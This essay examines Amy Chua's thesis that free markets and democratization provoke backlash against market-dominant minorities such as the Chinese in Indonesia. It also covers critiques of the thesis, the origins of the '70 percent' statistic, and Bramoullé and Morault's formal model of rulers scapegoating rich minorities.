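# Market-dominant minorities and ethnic backlash under democratization

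## Ethnic minorities that run much of a country's trade

In some countries a small ethnic minority owns a large share of the shops, trading houses and private companies, while most of the majority farms or works for low pay. The Chinese have long been such a minority in Indonesia, the Philippines and other parts of Southeast Asia. Families of Indian descent, whose forebears settled in East Africa under British rule, run much of the private business there, and a Lebanese diaspora has a similar role in West Africa. Until the Second World War, Jews in Eastern Europe ran many of the shops, inns and lending businesses that linked landlords and peasants. Rulers have often courted such groups in good years, then failed to protect them when conditions worsened. *Violence against Rich Ethnic Minorities* (Bramoullé and Morault, 2021) lists attacks on Indians in Zanzibar in 1964 and in Kenya in 1982,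 on Chinese in Indonesia in 1998 and on Lebanese in Ivory Coast in 2011.

The American legal scholar Amy Chua coined the usual name for these groups, "market-dominant minorities". In *Global Capitalism and Nationalist Backlash* (1999), she defines them as ethnic minorities that will keep or widen their economic lead under market reforms in the near to middle term. Some rich minorities do not qualify. Chua suggests in *Markets, Democracy, and Ethnic Conflict* (1999) that Russians in Kazakhstan, for example, may have owed their lead mainly to tsarist and Soviet favour, in which case open competition would erode it. She goes on to argue that free markets and majority rule together provoke attacks on market-dominant minorities. An older literature on "middleman minorities" focuses instead on what such groups do for a living.

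### How the positions arose

Most of these groups came as migrants. The largest waves of Chinese migration to Southeast Asia left China's southern coastal provinces in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, usually during famine or upheaval. Relatives and neighbours followed one another to the same towns, according to *Overseas Chinese Business Networks in Asia*, a 1995 study by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Speakers of the same dialect therefore clustered in the same place and often in the same line of business. They founded mutual-help societies that helped new arrivals settle and lent them money, and many Chinese entrepreneurs got their start from such a loan.

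Credit of this kind works best where courts work badly. A merchant who cannot sue for a debt will lend only to someone he can punish in another way. Inside the network, a man who cheats one member loses his reputation, and with it the custom and credit of the rest. Members can therefore trade on trust, quickly and cheaply, while an outsider, who has less to lose by cheating, finds it harder to borrow. *Democracy, Markets and Doomsaying*, the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's review of Chua's book *World on Fire* (2003), gives the same explanation in economic terms: repeated dealings and the threat to reputation lower transaction costs. DFAT's study, written to help Australian firms find Chinese partners, dwells on Chinese commercial flair, but it too warns against explaining Chinese success by any single factor, and it attributes part of that success to governments.

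The role of governments is well documented in Indonesia. According to *Chinese Big Business in Indonesia*, by the sociologist Christian Chua (2006; a different author from Amy Chua), the rulers of pre-colonial Java liked to leave trade to foreigners because a foreign merchant could not easily become a rival for the throne. Chinese traders could still assimilate and rise into the local elite at that time, but Dutch rule ended this. The Dutch East India Company, which founded Batavia (now Jakarta) in 1619, needed Chinese middlemen so badly that it sent expeditions to China to kidnap some. In 1740, fear of the growing settlement led to a massacre of about 10,000 Chinese, almost the city's whole Chinese population. Batavia's economy then broke down, and the company had to recruit more Chinese to replace those killed.

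The colonial state that succeeded the company in 1800 had too few officials to collect its own taxes, so it sold the right to collect them. Buyers paid a large sum in advance and took their profit from what they collected. Only a small Chinese elite could afford this, and its members then accumulated capital from opium, pawnshops and monopolies. Dutch law also restricted Chinese ownership of land and later kept Chinese out of the civil service. By 1892 Chinese owners still held 45 percent of the land that non-natives could legally own, but the restrictions generally pushed savings and talent into commerce. This pressure continued after independence. Under Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia from 1966 to 1998, unwritten barriers kept ethnic Chinese out of the civil service, the army and parliament, and state universities usually limited them to between 5 and 10 percent of students.

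The other three groups had similar histories. British officials in Kenya reserved the best highland farms for Europeans, which left Indian settlers to work in trade. Lebanese migrants in West Africa bought crops from farmers and sold them imported goods, operating at the level of trade below the large European firms. Polish nobles leased mills, taverns and estate revenues to Jews, and the Russian Empire later confined most of its Jews to its western provinces and limited their right to buy land. Rulers had alternated between expelling and inviting minorities long before any of these regimes existed. According to Bramoullé and Morault, Philip II of France expelled the Jews and confiscated their assets in 1182, but from 1198 he was signing treaties with neighbouring lords to bring them back.

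Wealth gained in this way brought little political power. Ginsburg attributes these groups' weakness to small numbers, immigrant status or lack of access to the state's means of coercion, and he points out that it made them ideal partners for autocrats. Christian Chua, following the political economist Richard Robison, argues that Indonesia's generals could safely enrich Chinese businessmen because these businessmen, unlike a business class drawn from the majority, could not use their money to seek control of the state. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens favoured a handful of Lebanese businessmen who controlled the diamond trade. The alliance funded his patronage network, and his government protected the Lebanese. Such bargains tend to perpetuate themselves, since ambitious young people from the minority go into business while their counterparts in the majority join the army or the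 bureaucracy. In Indonesia today, according to Fulcrum's *Danantara's Patriot Bond and the Unchanged Role of Chinese Indonesian Conglomerates*, big Chinese-owned firms still need political goodwill for permits, land and licences.

### Trading minorities and ruling minorities

Some economically dominant minorities have also held political power. In much of Latin America, a light-skinned elite of Spanish descent has historically held both, above a poorer majority of largely Indian descent. Amy Chua calls this a "pigmentocracy", a term she takes from sociologists, and grants that it differs from Southeast Asia, where the majority held political power and the minority economic power. But she considers the two dynamics "directly analogous", because in both regions a small group gains most from open markets and is later labelled foreign within its own country. She also counts the whites of South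 Africa as an economically dominant minority. At the end of the 1990s they made up about 14 percent of the population and owned more than 85 percent of the arable land. Chua notes that former colonizers of this kind secured their lead through military force and state power, which cannot explain the success of the Chinese, Indians or Lebanese.

Ginsburg doubts that the term "market-dominant minority" should cover all these groups. Immigrant traders may behave and fare quite differently from the remnants of a colonial regime, and some African groups on Chua's list are neither. The Bamileke of Cameroon prospered because they lived near trade routes. The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group, so they have less to fear from an election than the Chinese of Indonesia do.

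This objection has force, because elections have different effects depending on whether the wealthy minority also ruled. Suharto, his generals and most of his officials already belonged to Indonesia's majority, so free elections could only change which members of that majority governed. In South Africa, the first election open to all, in 1994, removed the wealthy minority from power. If a new government there had seized white farms, the seizure could be read as a response to white rule, and it would be hard to say how much market success contributed. Sri Lanka's Tamils fall somewhere between the two types, since by Chua's account they dominated both the economy and politics until the mid-1950s. Groups that were rich but never ruled, most clearly the Chinese of Indonesia and the Indians of East Africa, provide a better test of any claim about markets.

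### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

It is harder to establish how rich these groups were than most accounts suggest. The best-known claim is that the Chinese make up 3 percent of Indonesians and control 70 percent of the private economy. Amy Chua uses versions of it in both of her 1999 essays, and the footnotes lead to an article in the magazine *Asiaweek* of 20 October 1993, which cited a study by Sakura Bank and the Nomura Research Institute. According to that study, the Chinese made up 3.5 percent of Indonesia's population in 1991 and held 73 percent of the value of shares listed on its stock exchange. The figures for the Philippines were 2 percent and 50 percent.

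Retellings of the claim replaced "listed equity" with broader measures. Amy Chua writes of up to 70 percent of the "private economy", and Ginsburg, summarizing her book, has 70 percent of non-land assets. The version that Christian Chua found in news magazines, politicians' speeches and academic books is 70 percent of Indonesia's economy, which Hoon (2013), in *Evolving Chineseness, Ethnicity and Business*, calls a "popular assertion". A share of listed equity is a much narrower measure because it excludes the state oil company Pertamina, peasant farms, street stalls and any firm that never sold shares to the public. If listed companies produced a fifth of a country's output, to take a hypothetical figure, control of 73 percent of them would amount to less than 15 percent of the economy.

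George Aditjondro, an Indonesian sociologist who taught in Australia, gave a different account of the number's origin. BusinessWorld's *The myth of Chinese economic dominance* (1999) reports that he traced it to the 1995 DFAT study, which credited Chinese Indonesians with about 73 percent of listed companies by market capitalization, excluding firms controlled by governments or foreigners. *Asiaweek* had printed its figure two years earlier, so the Australian study cannot be the first source, though it may well have spread the number to the world's press. The 1991 figure may rest on the same exclusions, since the two percentages match, but Chua's footnote gives no method.

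Aditjondro also objected to the word "control". Relatives of Suharto were among the controlling owners of the Salim Group, the largest Chinese-run conglomerate. One of them, his cousin Sudwikatmono, reportedly controlled the group's bank together with two of Suharto's children. A statistician who assigns a whole company to the Chinese because a Chinese family owns 60 percent of it adds the other owners' 40 percent to the Chinese total.

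A more careful estimate still puts the Chinese far ahead in big business. Of the 30 largest private conglomerates in Indonesia in 1996, Christian Chua classes 26 as Chinese, with combined sales of about 30 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). That percentage overstates these firms' share of the economy, because a wholesaler who buys rice for 90 and sells it for 100 records sales of 100 but adds only 10 to GDP. But the estimate also omits all the smaller Chinese firms. It is fair to conclude that Chinese Indonesians dominated large private business and that nobody knows their share of the whole economy. The evidence for other countries is even thinner; Bramoullé and Morault note that systematic data on rich ethnic minorities do not exist.

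The population figure is also uncertain. The 2010 census counted 2.83 million Chinese Indonesians, or 1.2 percent of the population, according to Databoks' *1.2% of Indonesia's population is of Chinese ethnicity* (2017). Censuses record only those who declare themselves Chinese, and many may not have done so after decades in which it was safer to keep quiet. Christian Chua thought 5 to 6 million was more likely in the early 2000s.

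Whatever the right total, most of these people were not rich. DFAT reported that ethnic Chinese made up 86 percent of Southeast Asia's billionaires in the mid-1990s, but the same study found that the vast majority of Chinese businesses were small or medium-sized family concerns. Figures on billionaires or listed equity cover a few dozen families and don't measure the income of a typical shopkeeper or clerk. Christian Chua objects most strongly to generalizing from the tycoons to some 6 million others who shared little with them except an ethnic label. This generalization has practical consequences because, as Ginsburg observes, the victims of hostility typically come from the minority's lower and middle classes.

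### Democratization, majority rule and expropriation

Democratization is a move towards rule by elected government. It differs from established democracy, in which elections are routine and courts and parties have had time to settle, and from a breakdown of order, with which it is easily confused. Amy Chua treats the Rwandan genocide of 1994 as relevant to democracy because much of the majority supported it or took part. Ginsburg replies that few would call Rwanda at that time a democracy, and that if whatever a majority does counts as democratic, a link between democracy and attacks on minorities becomes true by definition.

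Majority rule is government by whoever wins the most votes, with or without legal limits on what the winners may do, and those limits may determine what happens to a minority. Chua uses "democratization" to mean little more than immediate elections with universal suffrage, but Ginsburg writes that the foreign agencies that promote democracy usually try to build independent courts and a free press alongside elections.

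Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or a crowd without full payment. Burma's military ruler Ne Win nationalized more than 15,000 enterprises in the 1960s and 1970s, many of them belonging to Indian families who had lived there for generations. A ban on entering a trade is milder and does not count as expropriation. Chua records that after the Second World War, Thailand barred its Chinese from 27 occupations and Cambodia barred its Chinese from 18. Many investment treaties require governments to compensate foreign investors in full for property they take, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did until a new treaty replaced it in 2020. But a Chinese shopkeeper with Indonesian citizenship is not a foreign investor in Indonesia, and so can rely only on Indonesian law.

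## The thesis that free markets and majority rule together provoke attacks

Amy Chua developed her argument in stages, adding elections late. Chua (1995), in *The Privatization-Nationalization Cycle*, asked why governments in Latin America and Southeast Asia kept selling industries to private owners and then taking them back. Mexico is typical. Porfirio Díaz, who ruled for most of the period from 1876 to 1911, courted foreign capital and seized communal land from Indian villages, and landowners and speculators bought the land cheaply. The economy more than tripled between 1877 and 1910. By the end of his rule, though, foreigners owned three-quarters of the mines, and about 800 landowners held more than 90 percent of rural land. A revolution followed, and in the 1930s President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized the railways and the oil industry. Mexico returned to private enterprise in 1940, to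 state ownership in 1958 and to private enterprise again in the 1980s.

Chua argued that free-market policy enriched two groups the majority regarded as foreign: foreign investors and what she called "foreigners within", such as the Chinese of Southeast Asia or Mexico's white landowners. Politicians could win a following by promising to take the nation's wealth back from both. As evidence, she noted that Southeast Asia's nationalizing governments, except Vietnam's, never tried to abolish private property and left the market mostly intact outside the industries they took. Committed socialists would have gone further, so ethnic nationalism is the better explanation. But such governments did not need elections to act. Burma's Ne Win was a general who had seized power, and Mexico's nationalizations grew out of a revolution. The 1995 argument therefore links markets to confiscation but leaves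 open whether democracy makes confiscation more likely.

Chua's *Markets, democracy, and ethnicity* (1998) added democracy to the argument and proposed a general model for poor countries. A 2000 article and the book *World on Fire* (2003) developed the model further.

### How the argument runs

The model begins with a government that sells state companies, lifts price controls and opens the country to trade. The people best placed to profit already have capital, credit and contacts abroad, and in the countries Chua has in mind they belong mostly to one minority. In *Vengeful majorities* (Prospect, 2003), she writes that foreign investors in the Philippines deal almost exclusively with Chinese Filipinos. The majority may gain as well. Cao (2004), reviewing Chua's book in *The Ethnic Question in Law and Development*, notes that she accepts that growth in the 1980s and 1990s almost certainly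 raised average incomes among Indonesia's non-Chinese majority. But Chua argues that a small rise in income does little to calm villagers who see the minority and its foreign partners grow far richer, especially if they come to own what people regard as the nation's, such as its oil, diamonds or teak.

Elections then give power to the poorer side. The fear that poor voters will use it to take property is much older than Chua's work. In the nineteenth century, the historian Thomas Macaulay called universal suffrage "incompatible with property". In *The Paradox of Free Market Democracy*, Chua (2000) offers three reasons why rich democracies mostly avoided this outcome. Growth and welfare programmes placated the poor. Political rules limited the majority's power, partly by denying many poor people the vote for generations and partly through constitutional protection of property. And many people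 accepted large inequalities because they believed they could rise themselves. Chua presents this explanation as a hypothesis that she can make plausible but cannot prove.

Chua argues that poor countries in the 1990s mostly lacked these restraints and introduced universal suffrage quickly, whereas Western countries had extended the vote step by step. Corruption did act as a restraint in many poor countries, because rich people who can buy officials have less to fear from voters. Chua therefore concludes that a successful campaign against corruption would sharpen the conflict between markets and democracy.

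Ethnicity affects whom the poor see as on their side. Chua suggests that racism in the United States has made poor whites feel closer to rich whites than to poor blacks, splitting the poor majority. Where most of the rich belong to a visible minority, ethnicity instead separates the rich from the poor, and a politician can appeal to class and nation at once. This difference explains why the same degree of inequality might be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Chua treats Weimar Germany as a rare Western country that tried free-market democracy under conditions like those of many poor countries today, with catastrophic results.

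The last step depends on politicians. Chua (2014) restates the book's argument in *A world on the edge*, writing that competition for votes encourages demagogues who blame the minority and demand the country's wealth for its "true owners". The minority's farms are easier to promise than new schools because the farms already exist, while schools require money and take time to show results. Once one candidate gains votes this way, rivals have a reason to go further, a contest political scientists call "ethnic outbidding". Ginsburg, citing the conflict researcher Ted Gurr, replies that outbidding is an exceptional result of democratization. If so, this is the weakest step in the argument, since a majority with a grievance may still elect someone who campaigns on something else.

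### Three kinds of backlash

In her 1999 lecture, Chua says that once this process begins, at least one of three outcomes becomes highly probable. The most common is a backlash against markets, in which the state takes the minority's property or restricts its trade. In Zimbabwe, whites made up about 1 percent of the population and controlled 70 percent of the best land. Robert Mugabe won the 1980 election after promising to expropriate that land, and he later encouraged the violent seizure of 10 million acres. According to Prospect's essay, this campaign was timed for the elections of 2000 and 2002.

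A backlash against democracy favours the minority. The ruler suppresses political competition and protects rich businessmen, who pay him for it. Chua's example is Siaka Stevens's alliance with Lebanese diamond dealers in Sierra Leone. The country had denied citizenship to its Lebanese minority after independence in 1961, but Stevens reversed course as he turned his elected office into a dictatorship in the early 1970s. Chua traces the country's later civil war, which killed some 75,000 people, in significant part to that alliance. Ginsburg objects that the violence was not aimed at the Lebanese. The alliance fits Chua's description well, but the war is poor evidence of hatred towards a rich minority.

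The most severe backlash is violence intended to eliminate the minority. Chua's examples include Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. By the 1990s, income per head in Yugoslavia's north, home of the Croats and Slovenes, was three times that in the south. In March 1991 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević said that if Serbs did not know how to do business, at least they knew how to fight. The pattern of killing does not match that remark. In a 2003 review of Chua's book for The American Prospect, Sasha Polakow-Suransky noted that Bosnian Muslims and Kosovo Albanians, both comparatively poor groups, suffered the worst of the violence.

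### The remedies

Chua argues against postponing elections until poor countries are rich, which some commentators had recommended with authoritarian Singapore as their model. In her Prospect essay, she answers that a country that asks for a competent autocrat may get an Idi Amin. She favours market-led growth combined with constitutionally limited democracy. The difficulty is giving the majority a stake in the economy before resentment leads to a backlash.

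Her milder proposals are better education, progressive taxes, social insurance and legal title for poor people to land they already occupy, an idea she takes from the economist Hernando de Soto. She acknowledges that poor states have too little to tax and no reliable way to pass the money on, and that closing the economic gap could take generations, if it is possible at all.

A more controversial remedy is to favour the majority by law. After riots in 1969, Malaysia adopted ethnic quotas for company ownership, university places and jobs. Between 1970 and 1992 the percentage of Malays in the country's most lucrative professional positions rose from 6 to 32. Most Malays did not escape poverty, but Mahathir Mohamad, the former prime minister, argued that having a few rich Malays at least let the poor say they did not serve only rich outsiders. Chua supports such preferences but warns that few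 countries can afford them, that the minority may leave with its skills and money, and that a partisan government can turn help for the majority into persecution.

Cao rejects this remedy. She says it assumes that a minority's market dominance leads to violence against that minority, and that a state can prevent the violence by reducing the dominance. She accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but still objects to policies that sort people by ethnicity. She argues that competition law could target monopolies and predatory practices regardless of who the owner is. That might work against a conglomerate with a protected market, but it would do little about thousands of small traders whose advantage, as Cao herself explains, comes from credit and trust within the group.

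Davis, Trebilcock and Heys also doubt the first premise. In *Ethnically Homogeneous Commercial Elites in Developing Countries* (2001), they agree with Chua that a minority's dominance may well persist under free markets, but they point to the Lebanese of the Caribbean, an economically dominant minority that has suffered no significant violence. If dominance alone does not provoke attacks, a policy that reduces it may impose large costs and remove little of the danger.

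Chua places her greatest hopes in the minorities themselves. She urges them to give up bribery and the exploitation of workers, and to make visible contributions to the countries where they prosper, as wealthy Indians did when they helped create the University of Nairobi. Ginsburg asks why more of them have not tried this. He suggests that a conspicuous gift may advertise the wealth that people resent.

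### The conditions for a backlash

Chua limits her model to countries that meet "certain specified conditions". Her 1999 lecture names economic underdevelopment and a market-dominant minority among them. The abstract of a paper on Indonesia, also called *The Paradox of Free Market Democracy*, mentions rapid democratization, pervasive poverty, ethnic division and a history of resentment. Taken together, her texts yield six conditions:

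1. A small group differs visibly from the majority, which regards it as an outsider. Chua states that the group must be identifiable. She only implies that it must be small, and her examples include the Bengalis of Assam in India, who make up roughly 40 percent of the state's population.
2. The group dominates the economy, and open markets maintain or widen its lead. Chua states this in her definition of a market-dominant minority.
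3. The majority is poor and sees little gain for itself from markets. Chua states this, and she adds that the majority may in fact be better off than before.
4. Political power passes to that majority. Chua states this.
5. Politicians profit from resentment of the group. Chua states that elections give them this incentive. She only implies that it is a separate condition, which could fail if voters ignore such appeals.
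6. Legal limits on the winners are weak. Chua states that "unrestrained majority rule" is dangerous in these countries. She only implies that strong courts and secure property rights could prevent a backlash by themselves.

The list omits a history of resentment because resentment is one of the things the thesis should explain. If hatred of the minority had to be intense before the reforms began, markets would have done little to produce it.

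### Objections to the concepts

Several reviewers liked the argument but were wary of its terms. The most damaging objection comes from Ginsburg, who argues that Chua's treatment of Rwanda is circular because she infers that the country was democratic from the majority's support for the killing. He adds that the Hutu government had begun inciting hatred of the Tutsi several years before negotiators proposed a power-sharing agreement in 1993.

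Chua's definitions from 1998 contain the best reply. She defines democracy as "simple majority rule", but democratization as any reform that increases electoral competition or the political weight of the majority. A country can therefore democratize long before it becomes a democracy. In her Prospect essay she writes that Hutu extremists exploited ethnic divisions especially after American and French pressure to democratize in the early 1990s. This defence avoids the circularity because it points to an outside event that could have had a different result. It also makes popular participation in the killing irrelevant to whether democracy caused it. The remaining question is whether the pressure led to the incitement, and the two came too close together for their sequence alone to settle it.

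Zimbabwe raises a different problem. Ginsburg thinks it is a stretch to call Mugabe's regime democratic, because his troops killed between 6,000 and 20,000 civilians in Matabeleland in 1983, long before the farm seizures, and he won the 2002 election by fraud. Chua could answer that even a ruler who rigs an election is under pressure to win real supporters. This is plausible, but it changes the argument. Prospect's essay concedes that Mugabe might have lost an honest vote. If so, most voters had priorities other than white-owned land, and the seizures are better evidence of a ruler's fear of losing office than of the majority's demands.

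Chua uses "markets" just as loosely. Ginsburg writes that few economists would call Suharto's Indonesia a free market, and he has similar doubts about Myanmar, whose corrupt military government Chua calls "aggressively pro-market". She can reply that marketization, too, is a direction of change, and Myanmar did become more open after 1988. But if Indonesia's tycoons owed their lead to Suharto's favours rather than to competition, free markets should have reduced it, and the tycoons would not have been market-dominant by Chua's own definition.

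Chua answers that favours usually result from dominance rather than cause it. Most of these minorities, she writes in Prospect, do well at every level of society, down to the smallest shopkeepers, who rarely have useful political connections. This is a good defence for shopkeepers but a much weaker one for the conglomerates, and the famous 70 percent figure came from the stock exchange, where the large firms were.

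The legal scholar Jill Goldenziel, in *Fire Prevention* (2005), shares Ginsburg's concern that Chua groups dissimilar minorities together. She distinguishes minorities that rose with a government's help from those that received none or suffered persecution. When people see a minority as the partner of a fallen dictator, as with the Chinese of Indonesia, an attack on it may express anger at the old regime, at markets or at the group itself, and an observer cannot easily tell which. A minority that the old regime did not favour would therefore give clearer evidence.

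Goldenziel also questions the inclusion of Russia's Jews, whose dominance Chua infers from the fact that six of the seven richest oligarchs were of Jewish origin. Ordinary Russians may not have known this, and an old antisemitism that people could suddenly express freely might explain the hostility on its own. Chua's best reply is that voters act on what they think the minority owns, whether or not they are right. But that reply requires evidence of what voters thought, which a list of billionaires does not provide. In Brazil, people intermarry widely, and census takers have recorded about 300 racial categories, from "sour milk" to "bamboo brown". Brazil therefore fails the first condition, and Chua could drop it without harming the rest of her argument.

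Goldenziel criticizes Chua for discussing almost no democratic reforms other than national elections. A free press, independent courts and local elections may each affect a minority differently, and the order in which they are introduced may also matter. She suggests that incomplete democratization may cause the violence. Chua would probably accept much of this, since she also wants limits on the majority. But Goldenziel's explanation can also become circular. If a country counts as democratized only once it protects minorities, no attack on a minority can count as evidence against democratization.

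It is also unclear which institutions would protect a very small group. Allocating seats by population would give the Chinese in the Philippines about one seat in a hundred. Goldenziel recognizes this and considers letting such minorities veto laws that directly affect them, with independent judges to prevent abuse. A veto might stop a confiscation law, but it would not stop a government from allowing crowds to seize shops.

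### What a test would require

To test the thesis, researchers must define democratization independently of how the majority then behaves, for example as the introduction of elections that the ruling party could lose. They must also date the market reforms and establish whether the minority kept its economic lead after them. Because Chua's claim is about markets and elections together, they must separate the effect of markets, the effect of elections and any extra effect of having both.

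Suppose, using invented figures, that a rich minority's yearly risk of a serious attack is 2 percent under a dictator with a closed economy. Elections alone or open markets alone raise it to 3 percent. If markets and elections each add some danger but do not make each other worse, a country with both should have a risk of 4 percent. Chua's thesis implies a figure well above that, perhaps 8 percent.

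Ginsburg accuses Chua of moving between ethnic tension, which is common, and ethnic violence, which is rare. A slogan such as "Kenya for Kenyans" is evidence only of tension. Chua's three backlashes also cover opposite events, since a government that confiscates the minority's property and a dictator who protects it both confirm the model. Unless a test counts these outcomes separately, almost nothing could refute the thesis except a new democracy with open markets where the rich minority remains safe.

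Ginsburg argues that South Africa is such a country. It introduced majority rule and market reforms at about the same time in the 1990s, yet when he wrote, about a decade later, it had seen neither large-scale expropriation nor widespread violence against whites. He says Chua's only evidence that expropriation was coming was one rally of 5,000 people. Chua could defend her thesis by appealing to the sixth condition, because South Africa's 1996 constitution protects property and requires compensation for expropriation. This is a reasonable defence, provided that researchers judge the strength of legal limits before they know how a country fared. Otherwise they could explain away any peaceful transition by saying that its laws must have been strong enough.

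It is also not entirely clear how large an effect Chua claims. In her book she calls the spread of markets and democracy "a principal, aggravating cause" of ethnic violence outside the West, but in Prospect she denies claiming that free-market democracy leads to more ethnic conflict than authoritarianism or communism does. Both statements can be true if the danger arises mainly during the transition, or only in countries with a market-dominant minority. Ginsburg notes that a small effect would give governments little reason to rethink their support for democracy abroad.

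If the danger lies in the period of change, elections may not be its source. Ginsburg proposes that any political transition, towards democracy or away from it, creates uncertainty that ambitious leaders can exploit. Idi Amin took power in a coup and expelled Uganda's Asians without an election. To tell this explanation apart from Chua's, researchers would have to compare attacks on rich minorities after coups and collapses with attacks after competitive elections are introduced.

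## The rival explanation that rulers direct anger at the minority to save themselves

Medieval kings, like Idi Amin, could turn on a rich minority even though they had no election to win. In 1234 Louis IX of France cancelled a third of the debts owed to Jewish lenders. According to Bramoullé and Morault, he made no money from the lenders' ruin but gained popular support. Scapegoating, in which a ruler deliberately turns popular anger from himself to another group, needs neither elections nor free markets. If it explains most attacks on rich minorities, elections are not the main danger to them. Elections might even protect a minority by removing a ruler who would otherwise direct anger at it.

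The economists Bramoullé and Morault turned this idea into a formal model. They adapted Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of dictatorship, which had treated the rich and the powerful as a single elite, by separating the two groups.

### Three groups and their choices

A small political elite ("the ruler") controls the government and collects rents, meaning income from sources such as oil or foreign aid. A small rich minority runs the formal economy, while the poor majority lives from farming and petty trade. The ruler can tax only the formal economy. There are no elections and no hatred between groups, and each group simply wants as much money as it can get.

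The ruler moves first, setting a tax rate, τ, on the minority's income and deciding how much cash to give the majority. The majority then attacks the ruler, attacks the minority or stays peaceful. If it attacks the ruler, he flees abroad and lives on money he has hidden there, and the majority never receives the cash. If it attacks the minority, it takes everything the minority has left after tax and still receives the cash.

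Violence destroys a share of the wealth, μ, including part of the attackers' own income. Suppose the majority has 300 and could seize another 100. If μ is 0.25, it ends up with three-quarters of 400, or 300, so it gains nothing by attacking. If μ is lower, it gains from an attack, so the threat is higher. Bramoullé and Morault use a low μ to represent times when people can easily act together, such as a harvest failure, a recession or the end of a war.

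Taxation also has a cost, C(τ), which includes administration and the business that taxes discourage. A ruler with nothing to fear raises the rate until a further increase would cost as much as it brought in, and hands out nothing.

Without a rich minority, the ruler is the only possible target. When μ is high, he keeps all his rents. At intermediate values, he pays the majority just enough that they would gain nothing by revolting, and the payment rises as μ falls. When μ is very low, paying would leave him with less than he has hidden abroad, so he flees. Suppose the ruler has rents of 100 and hidden savings abroad of 40, and the majority has an income of 300. He keeps all his rents if μ is at least 0.25, pays the majority if μ is between 0.1 and 0.25, and flees if it is below 0.1.

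Taxing a rich minority makes the ruler wealthier, and so a more tempting target. But the minority also gives the crowd someone else to rob. If the minority is still richer than the ruler after paying his preferred tax, the crowd will attack the minority without his encouragement. The ruler then keeps the tax high, pays nothing and lets the violence happen.

A ruler who is richer than the minority can survive by buying peace with handouts, or by cutting the minority's taxes to make it the better target. If the minority would still be poorer than he is after paying no tax, he must also promise the crowd a handout that it will receive only if it leaves him alone. One of these methods always works, so a ruler with a rich minority in his country can stay in power however low μ falls.

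### A worked example

Let the majority's income be 300, the minority's 200 and the cost of taxation τ². The ruler's preferred tax rate is then 50 percent. It takes 100 from the minority, of which 50 goes in costs and 50 reaches the ruler. The outcome depends on his rents:

| Ruler's rents | Ruler's total at a 50% tax | Minority's income after that tax | Peace without handouts | Ruler pays for peace | Crowd attacks the minority |
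|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 100 | μ of 0.25 or more | never | μ below 0.25 |
| 100 | 150 | 100 | μ of 0.333 or more | μ from 0.314 to 0.333 | μ below 0.314 |
| 300 | 350 | 100 | μ of 0.538 or more | μ from 0.308 to 0.538 | μ below 0.308 |

With rents of 40, the ruler has 90 and the minority has 100, so the crowd prefers to attack the minority. It does so when μ is below 0.25, because it can then keep more than 300 of the combined 400.

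With rents of 100, the ruler has 150 and is the richer target. If he buys peace, he keeps μ times 450, the sum of his own wealth and the majority's. At a μ of 0.32, he keeps 144 and pays 6. He can instead cut the minority's tax from 50 percent to about 29 percent, which leaves him and the minority with about 141 each. The crowd is then indifferent between the two, and Bramoullé and Morault assume that it picks the minority. Once μ falls below 0.314, peace would leave the ruler with less than 141, so he cuts the tax, giving up about 9 of his 150, and the minority loses everything.

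When rents are 300, even abolishing the tax would leave the minority with only 200, so the ruler must also hand out 100. The handout and the lost tax revenue together cost him 150. Because sacrificing the minority is expensive, he prefers to buy peace until μ falls to about 0.308.

A ruler who is richer than the minority therefore scapegoats it only as a last resort, and how soon he does so depends on how much he would lose by it. The ruler with rents of 100 loses little by scapegoating, so he spends almost nothing on peace. The ruler with rents of 300 spends money on peace under a much wider range of conditions, though only to protect himself.

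Bramoullé and Morault conclude that larger rents tend to reduce violence. In this example, they do so only once they exceed the minority's income of 200. As rents rise from 50 to 200, the value of μ below which the crowd attacks rises from 0.25 to about 0.36, and it falls back to 0.25 only when rents reach 450. A modest oil discovery could therefore put the minority in more danger. The minority's presence can also make violence more common overall. If there were no minority to rob, the ruler with rents of 100 and savings of 40 would face a revolt only when μ is below 0.1, but with a minority there is an attack whenever μ is below 0.314.

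The model supports part of Chua's argument. In the earlier example of a ruler with rents of 40, suppose market reforms double the minority's income to 400 and raise the majority's by a fifth, to 360. The crowd then attacks when μ is below about 0.36 instead of 0.25. Both groups are richer, but the minority is in greater danger because there is more to take from it. Chua makes a similar point about unequal growth, but she attributes the danger to resentment.

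The two accounts differ on the role of democracy. In Chua's, the minority is at risk because democratization gives power to the majority. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of revolt forces dictators to concede elections. A ruler who can turn a revolt against a rich minority does not have to concede them, so Bramoullé and Morault expect such a minority to delay democratization. This protection also gives a ruler a reason to invite a rich minority into the country.

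### Intermarriage and shared schools

In an extension of the model, some members of the political elite marry into the minority, and spouses care about each other's incomes. Marriage stands for any close tie, including shared schools and workplaces. The ruler counts a small part of the minority's income as his own, so he taxes that income less in quiet times and has a reason to protect it in dangerous ones.

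When the minority is the richer target, the ruler protects it by raising its taxes, since a poorer minority is less worth robbing. Suppose the ruler with rents of 40 values each unit of the minority's income at half a percent of a unit of his own. He will raise the tax to almost 55 percent before he gives up, and the crowd will attack only when μ is below about 0.23. Even this slight concern has an effect because taxing slightly above his preferred rate costs him almost nothing.

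When the ruler is a richer target than the minority, he cuts the minority's taxes instead of paying handouts. This leaves less money in the treasury for a crowd to seize and more with his in-laws, who belong to the minority. A tax cut for a rich minority in a crisis could be a favour or a betrayal, and an observer might not know which until the crowd acts.

Very close ties between the political elite and the minority's economic elite can prevent rulers from scapegoating the minority, because the crowd may come to see the two elites as one. Bramoullé and Morault suggest that this happened in Indonesia. Suharto played golf with his Chinese partners every week, and they went into business with his children. He suppressed an anti-Chinese labour movement in 1994, and when he fell in 1998, crowds attacked the Chinese. But this explanation goes beyond the formal results, most of which were derived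 by assuming that mixed marriages are rare. Suharto's Chinese friends were also a few tycoons, while most victims of such hostility come from a minority's lower and middle classes. The model gives everyone in the minority the same income and the same friends, so it cannot explain why shopkeepers suffered for the tycoons' connections.

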